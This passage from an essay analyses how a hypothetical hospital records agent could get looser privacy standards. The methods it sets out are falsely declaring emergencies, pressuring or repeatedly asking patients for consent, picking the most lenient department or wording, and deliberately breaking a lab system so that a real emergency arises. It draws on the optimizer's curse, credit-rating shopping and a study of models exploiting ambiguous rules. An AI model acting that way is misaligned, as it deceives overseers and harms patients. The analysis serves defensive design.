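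It also shows how someone could lower the standard. Suppose Zeno, with his new phone in his pocket, stops minding wasted walks, so that w falls to ten cents. The standard drops to 0.5, and he now knows where the shop is without having learned anything. Russell and Doris think a theory with this result must be wrong. They write, in a passage Weatherson quotes, that "not giving a damn, however enviable in other respects, should not be knowledge-making". They make the same complaint about money. A person with eight billion dollars may hardly notice losing one billion, and so might know things that a poorer person with the same evidence does not.

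Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore take the objection further. They imagine someone who wants to know whether penguins eat fish and, instead of studying penguins, has a drink to care less about the answer. This version is closest to the records agent, because the person changes what matters to them in order to get the lower standard.

### Does the objection prove too much?

Weatherson's 2011 reply is that indifference and wealth only remove an obstacle to knowledge, which philosophers call a defeater, and don't create the knowledge itself. In an example he takes from Gilbert Harman, a woman reads in a reliable source that a dictator has died, while many other sources falsely report that he is alive. She could easily have read those too and changed her mind, so she arguably doesn't know that he is dead. But if she has no interest in politics and will spend the day reading old novels, the false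 reports won't reach her, and Weatherson thinks she does know. Her indifference removes the obstacle, but her knowledge still comes from the reliable report.

In the book chapter *Changes*, Weatherson (2024) admits that the earlier replies "did not quite get to the heart of the matter". The main reply is now that the objection proves too much, because it would refute practically every theory of knowledge from recent decades. Those theories agree that a rational true belief can fall short of knowledge. If knowledge also depends on something besides rationality and truth, two people with the same evidence can differ in what they know because of something that seems unconnected to the truth.

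Weatherson illustrates this with Charlotte, who reads in a history book that Henriette Caillaux, who shot a newspaper editor in 1914, was acquitted. Suppose the first printing mistakenly said "convicted", and a second-hand shop had one copy from that printing and one corrected copy. Charlotte bought the corrected one only because she saw it first. Her belief is rational and true, but too lucky to be knowledge. If she instead reads only on a Kindle, and the electronic edition never contained the error, her preference for that format leaves no realistic chance of her being wrong, so she knows.

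Weatherson adopts Nilanjan Das's argument that it can't be absurd for knowledge to depend on interests, because reliability already does. Many theories of knowledge require a person's way of forming beliefs to be reliable in that person's environment. The relevant environment consists of the places where the person could easily have ended up, which depend on what the person cares about. Weatherson's own environment includes college towns around the world but excludes some places a short drive from home.

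The chapter also separates what knowledge depends on from what makes it knowledge. The First World War would not have started when it did if a giant asteroid had struck Sarajevo on 27 June 1914, but the absence of an asteroid doesn't help explain the war. Likewise, knowledge might depend on interests but be explained only by truth, belief and rationality. The 2017 survey accepts the result about the drinker for a person with excessive doubts about evil demons. If those doubts are blocking knowledge and a drink would remove them, having the drink doesn't seem like a bad plan.

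These replies count against the claim that knowledge could never depend on interests, but they do less to defend a person who stops caring on purpose. When Charlotte switches to a Kindle, or the woman in Harman's example spends her day with novels, each becomes less likely to end up with a false belief. When Zeno stops minding wasted walks, he is as likely to be wrong as before, and only the standard has changed. Still, his case is fairly innocent, because he is the one who would walk to the wrong corner, and if he truly doesn't mind, he loses little by being wrong.

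When the question is whether an act is permitted, the loss falls on somebody else. If the records agent stops caring about privacy, a leak harms the patients as much as before. The comparison with the asteroid doesn't help either, because an agent that wants permission doesn't need its declared purpose to explain why the act is permissible. It only needs the act to be permissible if it makes the declaration and forbidden if it doesn't.

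Permission can sometimes reasonably depend on interests. The ambulance driver's exception causes little trouble as long as a dispatcher decides when there is an emergency. Trouble arises when an agent can choose an interest because of the standard that goes with it.

Weatherson also treats acts that might harm others as a special case. In an example from Jessica Brown, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning, and they decide to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient under anaesthetic, she stops to read the notes. A nurse explains to a puzzled student that the surgeon of course knows which kidney it is, but shouldn't operate before checking. In the 2011 paper, Weatherson suggests that the surgeon may have a duty to check that isn't just a matter of getting the best expected result, and that breaching it would be worse than the small effort of looking. So even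 if her interests affect what she knows, knowing which kidney is diseased may not be enough to permit the operation. The duty to check need not weaken if she stops caring about the patient.

### Counting everyone's stakes

Another way to answer Russell and Doris is to count more people's interests. Grimm, in *Knowledge, Practical Interests, and Rising Tides*, considers Hannah, who believes her bank will be open on Saturday because it was open on a Saturday two months ago. If nothing much depends on it, most people would probably say she knows. But suppose Allan, a colleague of the people judging her belief, will be evicted unless he can deposit his pay in time. Neither Hannah nor her judges have anything at stake, yet Grimm thinks it natural to say she doesn't know. On his view, the highest stakes set the standard, whether they belong to the believer, the judge or certain third parties.

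This deals with the drinker. Let sₐ be the standard that the believer's own stakes would set, and t the highest standard that anyone else's would set. The standard that applies is the larger of the two, so it can't fall below t however little the believer cares, unless the believer can also change the stakes that set t.

Grimm supports the view with Edward Craig's story about where the concept of knowledge came from. People needed a way to mark good sources of information about, for instance, which mushrooms are edible. At first each person would have judged sources by their own needs. But people depend on one another for information, so each had reason to want the others to take everybody's needs into account, and the concept gradually changed to reflect those shared needs.

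Almost any fact could matter enormously to somebody. We can imagine a person whose life depends on the 323rd number in the telephone directory of Wichita, Kansas. If every imaginable person counted, the standard would be so high that nobody would know anything. Grimm therefore counts only people who "might actually" rely on the belief. In his example, a host with a bowl of peanuts on the table has reason to consider moving it if a friend with a severe allergy may really stop by tomorrow, but not merely because such a visit is conceivable.

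In the hospital, the same approach would keep the standard high because the patients have a stake in privacy, whatever the agent wanted. But an agent may be able to influence who might turn up. If a host asks the allergic friend to stay away, the host no longer has to move the peanuts, and the friend is safe. An agent that keeps patients from hearing about a disclosure also has fewer people to answer to, but the patients are just as exposed. So a rule about permission should count everyone the act affects, whether or not they could ever find out about it.

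Stakes also affect permission less predictably than they affect knowledge, because higher stakes may always call for more evidence but don't always call for more privacy. The hospital's emergency standard is only 20 because an unconscious patient may die if the doctor can't open the file. That patient has a great deal at stake in keeping the file closed and even more in having it opened, so a rule that follows the highest stakes would give the loosest standard in the table. Someone has to weigh the two interests, and the patient is the obvious person to do it when awake.

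### Consent as the setter of context

Surgery is davidad's example of a boundary crossing that isn't a violation, because the patient has agreed to let the surgeon cut through their skin. In Critch's more general version, a crossing isn't a violation if it proceeds by the other system's own decision rule. The patient follows their own rule when they hear the surgeon's explanation, think it over and sign the form.

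One advantage of this answer is that consent lets the hospital apply a different standard to each patient without guessing. One patient may want every specialist in the country to see a file, while another with the same illness wants hardly anybody to see it. Another advantage is that the agent can't loosen either standard by redescribing its own purpose or by ceasing to care. But a patient's consent doesn't cover everyone the file affects. Genetic results also reveal something about the patient's brothers and sisters, who haven't signed anything, so their stakes would still have to count separately.

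A bigger problem is that the agent can influence the patient. Suppose the records agent tells a patient, falsely, that people who refuse to share their files will lose their place on the waiting list. The patient reads the message, becomes frightened and signs. If the standard requires only that the patient's own decision rule be followed, nothing has gone wrong, because this patient would sign after receiving such a message from anyone. Critch's leakage measures don't count the lie as leakage either, since it reaches the patient through perception.

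Let M be the set of messages the agent can send, and let D(m) be the patient's answer to message m. The answer determines the context and its standard, say 20 for yes and 80 for no. The agent can then reach the context set by D(m) for every m in M. If any message would get a yes, the agent can get the standard of 20, just as it could when it filled in the purpose field itself. Giving the patient the role of Lewis's master doesn't prevent this, because although only the master's words move the boundary, the slave may still be able to affect what the master says.

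A defender of Critch could answer that the deceived patient never agreed to the disclosure that took place. The patient agreed to share the file to stay on the waiting list, and the disclosure had nothing to do with the list. This seems right about lies, but manipulation doesn't always involve a lie. Suppose the agent just keeps asking, and each request has an independent 5 percent chance of getting a yes through inattention. After 50 requests, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. The AI in Arbital's story that plans an advertising campaign for heroin might not need to say anything false either.

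The hospital also cannot require that the patient's answer be independent of everything the agent does. A patient has to hear about an operation before agreeing to it, and a surgeon who recommends one is trying to influence the answer, usually for good reasons.

The hospital could instead judge the message as a separate act with its own standard, much as Robinson would punish the schemer for starting the forest fire rather than for burning the farm. The hospital would then need a cut-off between explaining and manipulating, and where that belongs seems to depend on purpose. A surgeon in an emergency may reasonably get consent with three sentences, while a researcher who wants the same patient's file for a study should probably explain much more. If the agent can choose which standard applies to its message, it can choose the surgeon's, and the patient will decide with less information than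 the hospital intended.

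## How choosing among many standards selects for errors: the optimizer's curse

The argument so far has assumed that each of the hospital's standards is right for its context. But people set standards with limited time and information, so some are too strict and others too loose. An agent that can choose among many standards will tend to end up under one that somebody set too low by mistake. Statisticians know this effect from a slightly different setting, where a person picks the option with the best estimate and is later disappointed.

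### Why the best estimate disappoints

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. They define an option's true value as what an analysis with unlimited time and money would find. The estimates come from a cheaper analysis, such as a $50,000 consulting study. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero.

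In the simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. A decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect a disappointment of 0.85, since that option is worth zero. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

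The curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the highest estimate then often belongs to the best option. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart. At a separation of 1.0, the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time, and the 2006 paper reported an expected disappointment of only 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the simulation, which raised that figure to 0.54, and raised the figure for a separation of 2.0 from 0.05 to 0.21. Real differences therefore reduce the disappointment much less than the original paper suggested.

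The wrong figures seem to compare the winning estimate with the true value of the best option, which the decision maker often hadn't picked. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes this gap from the one between the winning estimate and the true value of the option picked. People often confuse the two, which differ by the regret, or what the decision maker loses on average by sometimes picking an inferior option. At a separation of 1.0, the decision maker picks the middle option a little over a fifth of the time and loses 1, and occasionally picks the worst and loses 2, so the average regret is about 0.32. Adding that to 0.22 gives 0.54, the gap for the option picked.

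The curse doesn't depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for any unbiased estimates. Let Vᵢ be the estimate for option i and μᵢ its true value. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option with the highest true value. Then

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The left inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as w, and the right one holds because w's estimate is at least as high as b's. The last term is the error in the estimate for one fixed option, so it averages zero. The expected disappointment is the average of the first term and must therefore be at least zero.

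When the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* stresses that the mistake is believing that estimate.

### From estimates to standards

The same arithmetic applies to standards, with the lowest in place of the highest. A comment under that post gives the example of contractors bidding for a job, where the lowest bidder wins and has probably underestimated the cost.

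Suppose a hospital group has N departments that handle the same kind of record for the same purpose, and the right standard for all of them is 60. Each department writes its own standard and makes an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ. The errors average zero, so the departments are neither too lax nor too strict as a group. An agent that can send its request through any department will choose the one with the lowest standard.

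Let m_N be the expected maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. (It is a different quantity from m, the lowest standard within the agent's reach.) Smith and Winkler's 0.85 is m₃. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the lowest of N draws averages −m_N, and so the lowest of the N standards averages

60 − σ m_N.

With σ = 10, the results are as follows.

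| Departments within reach, N | m_N | Lowest standard, on average | Chance that some standard is below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 51.5 | 7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 44.6 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 34.9 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 27.6 | almost 100% |

A single department is very unlikely to set a standard more than 20 points too low, but among 100 departments at least one probably has. Each additional department reduces patients' protection by less, however. Going from one to ten lowers it by about 15 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by only 7 more.

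Suppose half the departments are careful, making errors with a standard deviation of 5, and half are careless, with a standard deviation of 15. The chance that a department's standard falls below 40 is about one in 30,000 for a careful department and about one in eleven for a careless one. An agent that looks for the lowest standard will nearly always find it in a careless department, even though careless departments are no more lenient on average.

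In Smith and Winkler's setting, the decision maker bears the loss when the winning estimate proves wrong, and so has a reason to distrust it. The records agent has no such reason, because it seeks a low standard, and a standard set low by mistake permits as much as one set low on purpose. Learning which standards are mistakes only helps the agent find them.

### When the errors go together

Departments often make the same mistakes because they copy one another's policies or consult the same lawyers. Smith and Winkler use a small example to show that shared errors weaken the curse, and the example can be adapted to departments. Suppose two departments each set a standard that is equally likely to be 50 or 70. If their errors are independent, at least one standard is 50 in three cases out of four, so the lower of the two averages 55. If they always make the same error, both standards are 50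 half the time and 70 the other half, so the lower one averages 60 and the agent gains nothing by choosing.

Between these extremes, let ρ be the correlation between any two departments' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Each error then has two parts, one that all the departments share, with a variance of ρσ², and one of the department's own, with a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves every standard by the same amount, so it can't affect which is lowest, and it averages zero. Only the departments' own parts give the agent something to choose among, and their standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ). The average shortfall is therefore

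σ √(1 − ρ) m_N.

A correlation of 0.75 halves it. With 100 departments and σ = 10, the lowest standard then averages about 47.5 instead of 34.9.

A hospital group could achieve this by giving every department the same template, but the standards would be no more accurate. If the template is 15 points too low, every department's standard will be about 15 points too low. Collecting more opinions doesn't help much either if the people giving them think alike. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) models mathematically how errors travel through panels and selection procedures, and calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges. Averaging leaves the errors that judges share and removes those that differ from judge to judge, which are also the ones an agent can exploit by choosing its judge.

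### Errors and real differences

So far the departments all needed the same standard, but we let standards vary because contexts need different ones. A psychiatric clinic should probably protect its files more strictly than a department that fits glasses. Suppose the right standards for 100 contexts follow a bell curve centered on 60 with a standard deviation of τ = 10, which is the warranted variation. The people who write the standards add independent errors, whose standard deviation σ is also 10.

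Variances add, so the written standards have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. The lowest of the 100 is on average 14.1 × 2.51, or about 35.5, points below the mean of 60, which puts it at about 24.5. When a written standard is unusually low, its context probably deserves a fairly low standard, and its author probably also erred on the low side. The two sources of variation are equally large here, so each accounts on average for half of the 35.5 points. The context with the lowest written standard therefore deserves a standard of about 42.3, and the other 17.7 points are error.

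In general, the fraction of the distance that is warranted is

λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

which Arbuzov calls the reliability. The rest, 1 − λ, is error. Arbuzov's formula for the expected error in the winning figure, rewritten in this notation, is σ√(1 − λ) m_N, and with the figures above it also gives 17.7.

If all 100 contexts deserved a standard of 60, the lowest written standard would be 25.1 points too low. When the contexts deserve different standards, the error shrinks to 17.7 points. It also shrinks in Smith and Winkler's examples with separated options. But the total fall grows from 25.1 points to 35.5, because the agent can exploit the real differences as well as the mistakes.

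The two kinds of choice the records agent might have lie near opposite ends of this range. If three privacy officers would hold the same request to standards of 75, 60 and 35, nearly all of the variation is error, because the request is identical. An agent that picks its officer is exploiting the optimizer's curse. The hospital's standards of 80 for research, 60 for routine service and 20 for emergencies differ because the purposes differ. An agent that falsely declares an emergency gets a standard of 20 even if the hospital has made no errors.

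### What a correction can remove

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat every estimate with what they call "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the estimates, the decision maker writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values, and how accurate the estimates are likely to be. The decision maker then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, to move each estimate part of the way toward the prior mean, and picks the option with the best corrected estimate. If the prior and the assumed accuracy are right, the expected disappointment is zero.

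For the 100 contexts, the corrected standard is

60 + λ(s − 60),

where s is the written one. With λ = 0.5, every standard moves halfway towards 60. The lowest moves from 24.5 to about 42.3, which is what its context deserves on average.

The correction therefore removes the 17.7 points of error, but the agent can still get a standard of 42.3 for a request that deserves 60. Better statistics can't close the remaining gap, since 42.3 is a correct standard for the context it belongs to. The optimizer's curse makes the fall to the loosest standard worse, but the fall would happen without it. (Requiring every context to agree before an act is allowed would turn the curse around, since the strictest standard tends to be one that somebody set too high.)

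When some departments are more careful than others, the correction should move their standards less. Suppose the right standards again have a standard deviation of 10. A standard of 40 from a department whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 has a reliability of 0.8, so it moves only to 44. A standard of 30 from a department whose errors have a standard deviation of 15 has a reliability of about 0.31, so it moves to about 51. The correction therefore reverses their order, and the less careful department ends up with the stricter standard.

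Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian method requires somebody to know these distributions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that people who are unsure usually pick a prior that is too wide, which leaves some of the bias in place. If the hospital believes that the right standards have a standard deviation of 20 when it is 10, it will calculate a reliability of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The lowest standard then moves only to about 31.6, and almost 11 of the 17.7 points of error remain. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which also uses the average of the estimates to decide where to centre the corrected figures.

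Another approach, cross-fitting, needs no prior. An analyst uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another part to estimate its value, then swaps the two parts and averages the results. The luck that made an option win in one part doesn't carry over to the other. Berman and colleagues compared several such methods in simulated experiments and found that none was best throughout. For predicting how the chosen option would perform, cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were similar. The uncorrected estimate was better when they were far apart, because there was little bias to remove. Correction also usually makes the estimate more variable.

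A hospital could imitate this by having two committees independently set a standard for every context. If the agent chooses a context from one committee's list and the hospital applies the standard from the other, errors in the first list don't help the agent. In the example with 100 contexts, the standard the agent faces averages 42.3, the same as under a perfect Bayesian correction. This works only while the agent can't see the second list. After a few hundred requests, the agent could probably infer much of that list from which requests the hospital refused.

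The two committees must also make different mistakes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how badly splitting the data can fail when they don't. The paper examines analysts' use of a statistical model both to choose a policy, such as which refugees to settle in which cities, and to predict how well it will do. It identifies 55 papers published in *Management Science* in the past decade that reported the benefits of such policies, 53 of which relied on this method. Many analysts fit one model to choose the policy and another, on different data, to evaluate it. But if both models oversimplify the world in the same way, they will overestimate the benefits of the same choices.

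Bastani and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated refugee programme where no way of assigning people to cities could raise employment more than random assignment did. The usual method still reported gains of around 60 percent. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22 to 75 percent. The real programmes may still raise employment, and one of the teams whose work Bastani and colleagues criticised has since established gains by a method that doesn't rely on such a model. But the simulation shows that a second opinion protects against chance errors and not against a shared misconception. If both of the hospital's committees wrongly think that billing data reveals nothing about a patient's illness, both will set the billing standard too low, and the agent can find that low standard on either list.

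### Shopping for a credit rating

The credit rating market is one real setting in which to look for these effects. A company or bank that issues a bond usually pays an agency such as Moody's or S&P to rate how likely it is to repay, and many pension funds and insurers are allowed to buy only bonds with a high enough rating. Suppose a fund may buy a bond if its rating is at least T. If the bond's true quality is u and the agency's error is e, the rating is u + e, and the bond passes when u + e ≥ T, or equivalently when u ≥ T − e. An error in the bond's favour therefore has the same effect as a lower standard, so an issuer that picks the agency that rates its bond highest is picking the loosest standard.

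Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model an issuer that can privately obtain ratings from two agencies before deciding which to publish. Both agencies are honest and unbiased, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the issuer sees both ratings and publishes only the higher one, the published rating exceeds the true quality by an average of σ/√π, about 0.56σ. This is the same figure Smith and Winkler give for two equally good options.

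The issuer sometimes prefers to publish both ratings, because investors who are surer of what they are buying may pay more. Simple assets get nearly identical ratings, so the issuer gains little by choosing between them. When an asset is complex enough for the agencies to disagree widely, the higher rating is more flattering, so hiding the lower one is more profitable. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that average ratings can rise because assets have become harder to rate, even if the agencies are as honest as before. They also find that an issuer may deliberately make an asset more complex to get a wider choice of ratings. The records agent could similarly describe its request so vaguely that the privacy officers disagree about it.

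In this model, if issuers publish only their best rating, adding competing agencies either leaves the bias unchanged or increases it, because m_N grows with N. A regulator that licensed more agencies to improve ratings could therefore make them worse.

The bias disappears when ratings are extremely noisy, because investors give them so little weight that issuers stop buying them. It also depends on the model's assumption that investors take published ratings at face value. Skreta and Veldkamp defend this assumption for the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when complex assets were new and investors' experience came mostly from simple ones. Investors who understood that issuers choose which ratings to publish would treat a missing rating as a bad one, and issuers would then have to publish every rating.

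Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, examine investors who understand that issuers choose which ratings to publish. If investors can see which agencies an issuer has approached, shopping stops, because they assume the worst about any rating the issuer withholds. If the contacts are secret, a single published rating might be the only one the issuer obtained or the better of two. Investors then discount it by the right amount on average, but they can't tell which bonds deserve the discount, so some bad projects get funded.

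Investors can discount a rating because they decide what to pay, but a rule with a fixed cut-off doesn't allow this kind of adjustment. The hospital's software compares a score with the standard for the declared purpose, regardless of how many purposes the agent considered first.

### What happened in the bond markets

If issuers hide bad ratings, bonds with only one published rating should do worse than their rating suggests. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, tested this on 30,499 structured securities, or "tranches", which are slices of pools of mortgages and other debts. They estimated that agencies were 6.1 percentage points more likely to downgrade a tranche by January 2008 if it started with a single rating. The estimate was 7.5 points after controlling for each tranche's type and when it was issued.

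This fits ratings shopping, but the raw downgrade rates don't. Agencies downgraded about 13 percent of tranches with one rating, 16 percent of those with two and 22 percent of those with three. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that the riskiest and most complex securities may have needed several ratings to sell at all. The conclusion depends on how well the statistical controls account for such differences. Only about 6 percent of the tranches had a single rating, so hidden ratings can't explain most of the collapse.

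In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found evidence against pure shopping among collateralized debt obligations, a particularly complex kind of structured security. Tranches rated AAA, the top rating, by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a rating from only one of them. The agencies' published ratings rarely differed, even though their models often produced different results. When Moody's model allowed 10 percent more of a security to be rated AAA than S&P's model did, S&P typically raised its own figure by about 7 percent. Griffin and colleagues call this catering, meaning that agencies loosen their standards to avoid losing customers to a more lenient rival.

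Shopping and catering may both have occurred, in different parts of the market. He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, found that among mortgage-backed securities rated below AAA, tranches with one rating lost more than those with several, as expected if issuers shopped for ratings. Among AAA tranches, 93 percent had two or three AAA ratings, and the agencies agreed 97 percent of the time, which looks more like catering.

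Catering is worse than anything in the model with 100 departments. In that model the standards are fixed, so the average stays at 60 however hard the agent searches. But if the departments depend on the agent's business, they have a reason to lower their standards to attract it, and the average falls too. Making the departments more alike is then no protection, because they may all have become equally lenient.

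Some investors seem to account for ratings shopping. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found that new corporate bonds tended to have ratings from agencies that were generous to the issuer, especially when the bonds were complex. Investors demanded higher yields on these bonds, as Sangiorgi and Spatt's theory predicts.

Regulators have been easier to satisfy. American life insurers must hold more capital against bonds with worse ratings, and in 2017 the association of state insurance regulators proposed new capital charges that would cost some insurers much more than others. Drexler and Polacek (2026) found in *Market Knows Best* that the insurers facing larger increases turned more to private ratings, which go only to the party that pays for them. Bonds with these ratings defaulted more often than comparable bonds with public ratings. The difference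 was equivalent to about one step on the rating scale, or three steps among safer, investment-grade bonds. The study doesn't test whether insurers compared several private ratings and kept the best, so lenient agencies could also explain the result.

Skreta and Veldkamp had hoped ratings would be less biased if investors paid for them, since an investor gains nothing by deceiving itself about a bond. The insurers are investors who pay for these ratings, but a high rating also reduces the capital they must hold, so they, like an issuer, have a reason to want a generous one. Since January 2026, the regulators have been able to contest a rating they think is unreasonable.

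## Why a stated purpose stops being evidence once it is chosen

The hospital accepts a protection score of 20 in an emergency because, when a patient arrives unconscious, a delay usually does more harm than exposing the file. The word "emergency" on a request is evidence of such a situation, but the strength of that evidence depends on who writes the word and why.

In 1975, while discussing British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed what became known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In the hospital, the pressure comes from an agent that wants the standard attached to the word.

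### What a declaration is worth

Suppose the hospital handles 1,000 requests a week, 50 of them from real emergencies. At first, staff fill in the purpose and have no reason to lie. They declare an emergency for 48 of the 50 real ones and, by mistake, for 2 of the 950 ordinary requests. Then the records agent takes over and declares an emergency for a fifth of the ordinary requests, and later for every request.

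| | Real emergencies declared (of 50) | Ordinary requests declared (of 950) | Share of declarations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff declare honestly | 48 | 2 | 96% |
| Agent falsely declares a fifth | 48 | 190 | 20% |
| Agent declares everything | 50 | 950 | 5% |

Bayes' rule explains the fall. The odds that a declared emergency is real equal the odds before anyone reads the declaration, 50 to 950, multiplied by the likelihood ratio

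P(declared | real) / P(declared | ordinary).

With honest staff, this ratio is 0.96 divided by 2/950, or 456. When the agent falsely declares a fifth of the ordinary requests, the ratio falls to 0.96 divided by 0.2, or 4.8. When the agent declares everything, the ratio is 1 and the declaration is no longer evidence, so the hospital's estimate stays at the 5 percent it would have guessed without looking at the purpose field.

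The loose standard can then do more harm than good. Suppose that each use of it does one unit of harm to the patient's privacy and, in a real emergency, gives the patient four units of benefit. Patients gain 48 × 3 − 2 = 142 units a week when staff are honest, but lose 46 when there are 190 false declarations. The break-even point is 144 false declarations, about 15 percent of the ordinary requests. Doctors treating patients who arrive by ambulance still need the standard of 20, so raising it in response to the agent's false declarations would harm those patients.

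### Declared, caused and independent contexts

An emergency is independent if it arises regardless of what the agent wants, as when an ambulance brings in a patient. It is caused if the agent deliberately creates the circumstances that make it an emergency. It is declared if the agent writes the word "emergency" without changing the facts. The hospital had independent emergencies in mind when it chose 20.

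American networks for exchanging medical records, such as the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), depend heavily on declared purposes. The Sequoia Project's *Exchange Purposes (XPs)* (2025) requires an organisation to answer a TEFCA request labelled "required treatment" but not one labelled "payment". The Sequoia Project's *SOP Treatment XP Implementation* (2025) limits who may use the treatment label, because a required response gives the requester "broad, automated access" to records. The federal health technology office acknowledges in *What Makes TEFCA Different* that the need for more vetting became clear once networks began using the treatment purpose.

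A lawsuit over another network, Carequality, concerns the same weakness. In March 2026, Healthcare Dive reported that GuardDog Telehealth had admitted in a court filing that it requested records and gave them to law firms. GuardDog obtained them "by asserting a treatment purpose", according to the filing as quoted by the records software company Epic (2026), which brought the suit. *Company admits it diverted private patient records to law firms* (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, 2026) reports that Epic alleges various companies improperly took 300,000 records and attributes 6,000 of them to GuardDog. The larger figure is still an allegation, and Epic has dropped its claims against a firm it had accused of retrieving more than 100,000 records. That firm says it doesn't know who took them (Olsen, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*, 2026).

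GuardDog later disputed that its declarations were false. In a press release from Health Gorilla, the company that connected it to the network, GuardDog maintained that its services were always for treatment, including when it sent records to law firms. If "treatment" can be read that broadly, an agent may be able to reach a context with a loose standard without lying, by choosing how to interpret the word.

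Language models can do something similar with ambiguous rules. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to minimise a client's tax under a rule of the form "A and B or C". The client could owe 10 or 30 percent, depending on how the conditions were grouped. Every case had a second version with the two rates swapped, so a model that always grouped the conditions the same way would pick the higher rate half the time. The larger models and the commercial ones picked it less often, which means they changed their reading to suit the rate.

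Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, but still far from every time. The models often thought the government would want the client to pay less, so they may not have seen the low rate as a loophole. But a card game produced much the same pattern, and there the commercial models always recognised that their opponent would want them to score fewer points. When the rules of the game were unambiguous, these models followed them at least 93 percent of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had instructions to seek the low tax or the high score. The experiment shows that a model with a goal can pick the reading that serves that goal, but not how often today's models would do so without such instructions.

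### When the agent makes the label true

Contexts the agent itself causes are the hard case, because the agent doesn't have to say anything false. Suppose the records agent wants to send complete files to an outside laboratory, which the research standard forbids. It lets the hospital's own laboratory system fail. Patients now need test results within hours, only the outside laboratory can supply them, and it needs the complete files to do so.

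Suppose the failure harms each affected patient by 10 units, and sending the file under the emergency standard undoes 3 units of that harm. The patient ends up 7 units worse off than if the system had kept working, but would be 10 units worse off if the hospital insisted on the research standard. Anyone who judges only the disclosure should therefore approve it, even though the patient loses 7 units each time this happens.

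If the agent turned 190 ordinary requests into real emergencies instead of lying about them, the hospital's statistics would even improve. Of the agent's 240 declarations, 238 would be true, which is over 99 percent, compared with 96 percent for the honest staff.

The original regularity still holds, since loosening protection helps once there is an emergency. But the hospital had also assumed, probably without noticing, that the standard it set for emergencies wouldn't affect how many there were, and that assumption has failed. As with Robinson's schemer and the forest fire, the wrong lies in an earlier act, and the hospital would have to ask how the emergency began to find it.

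Heart transplants are a less sinister example of people changing the facts a rule depends on. In 2018 the United States replaced its three levels of urgency for adult heart patients with six. Patients on an intra-aortic balloon pump, a device that supports a failing heart, could get the second-highest priority if they met strict criteria for blood flow. Use of the pump to support patients until transplant then rose by more than 300 percent, according to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that the share of high-urgency candidates with a pump rose from 12 to 42 percent, although the definition of high urgency had also changed.

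Whether a patient has a balloon pump is a matter of fact, but doctors decide who gets one, and the rule treats the pump as a sign of how urgently the patient needs a heart. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* examined patients with certain inherited or structural heart conditions. Most were in the fourth tier when they joined the waiting list, but they tended to be in the second by the time of their transplant. The change seems to have come from the use of balloon pumps rather than from the exceptions the rules made for these conditions.

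None of this shows that doctors used pumps to move patients up the list. They may have chosen pumps because they are fairly easy to use and some patients can walk around with one. Deaths on the waiting list fell from 19 to 7 percent, while survival three years after transplant hardly changed, so the new system may well be better overall. But if doctors give pumps partly to raise a patient's priority, having a pump becomes weaker evidence that the patient needs the next heart most.

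### Four ways for a context to mislead

Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four ways a proxy U can fail to track a goal V once somebody optimizes U. To apply them to contexts, let U be how loose a context's written standard is, and let V be how loose the standard should be, given the situation.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person is probably not as good as the best player, who may be much shorter. The optimizer's curse is an example, and so is an agent finding a standard that somebody set too low by mistake. Garrabrant considers regressional Goodhart the mildest of the four types and the hardest to avoid.

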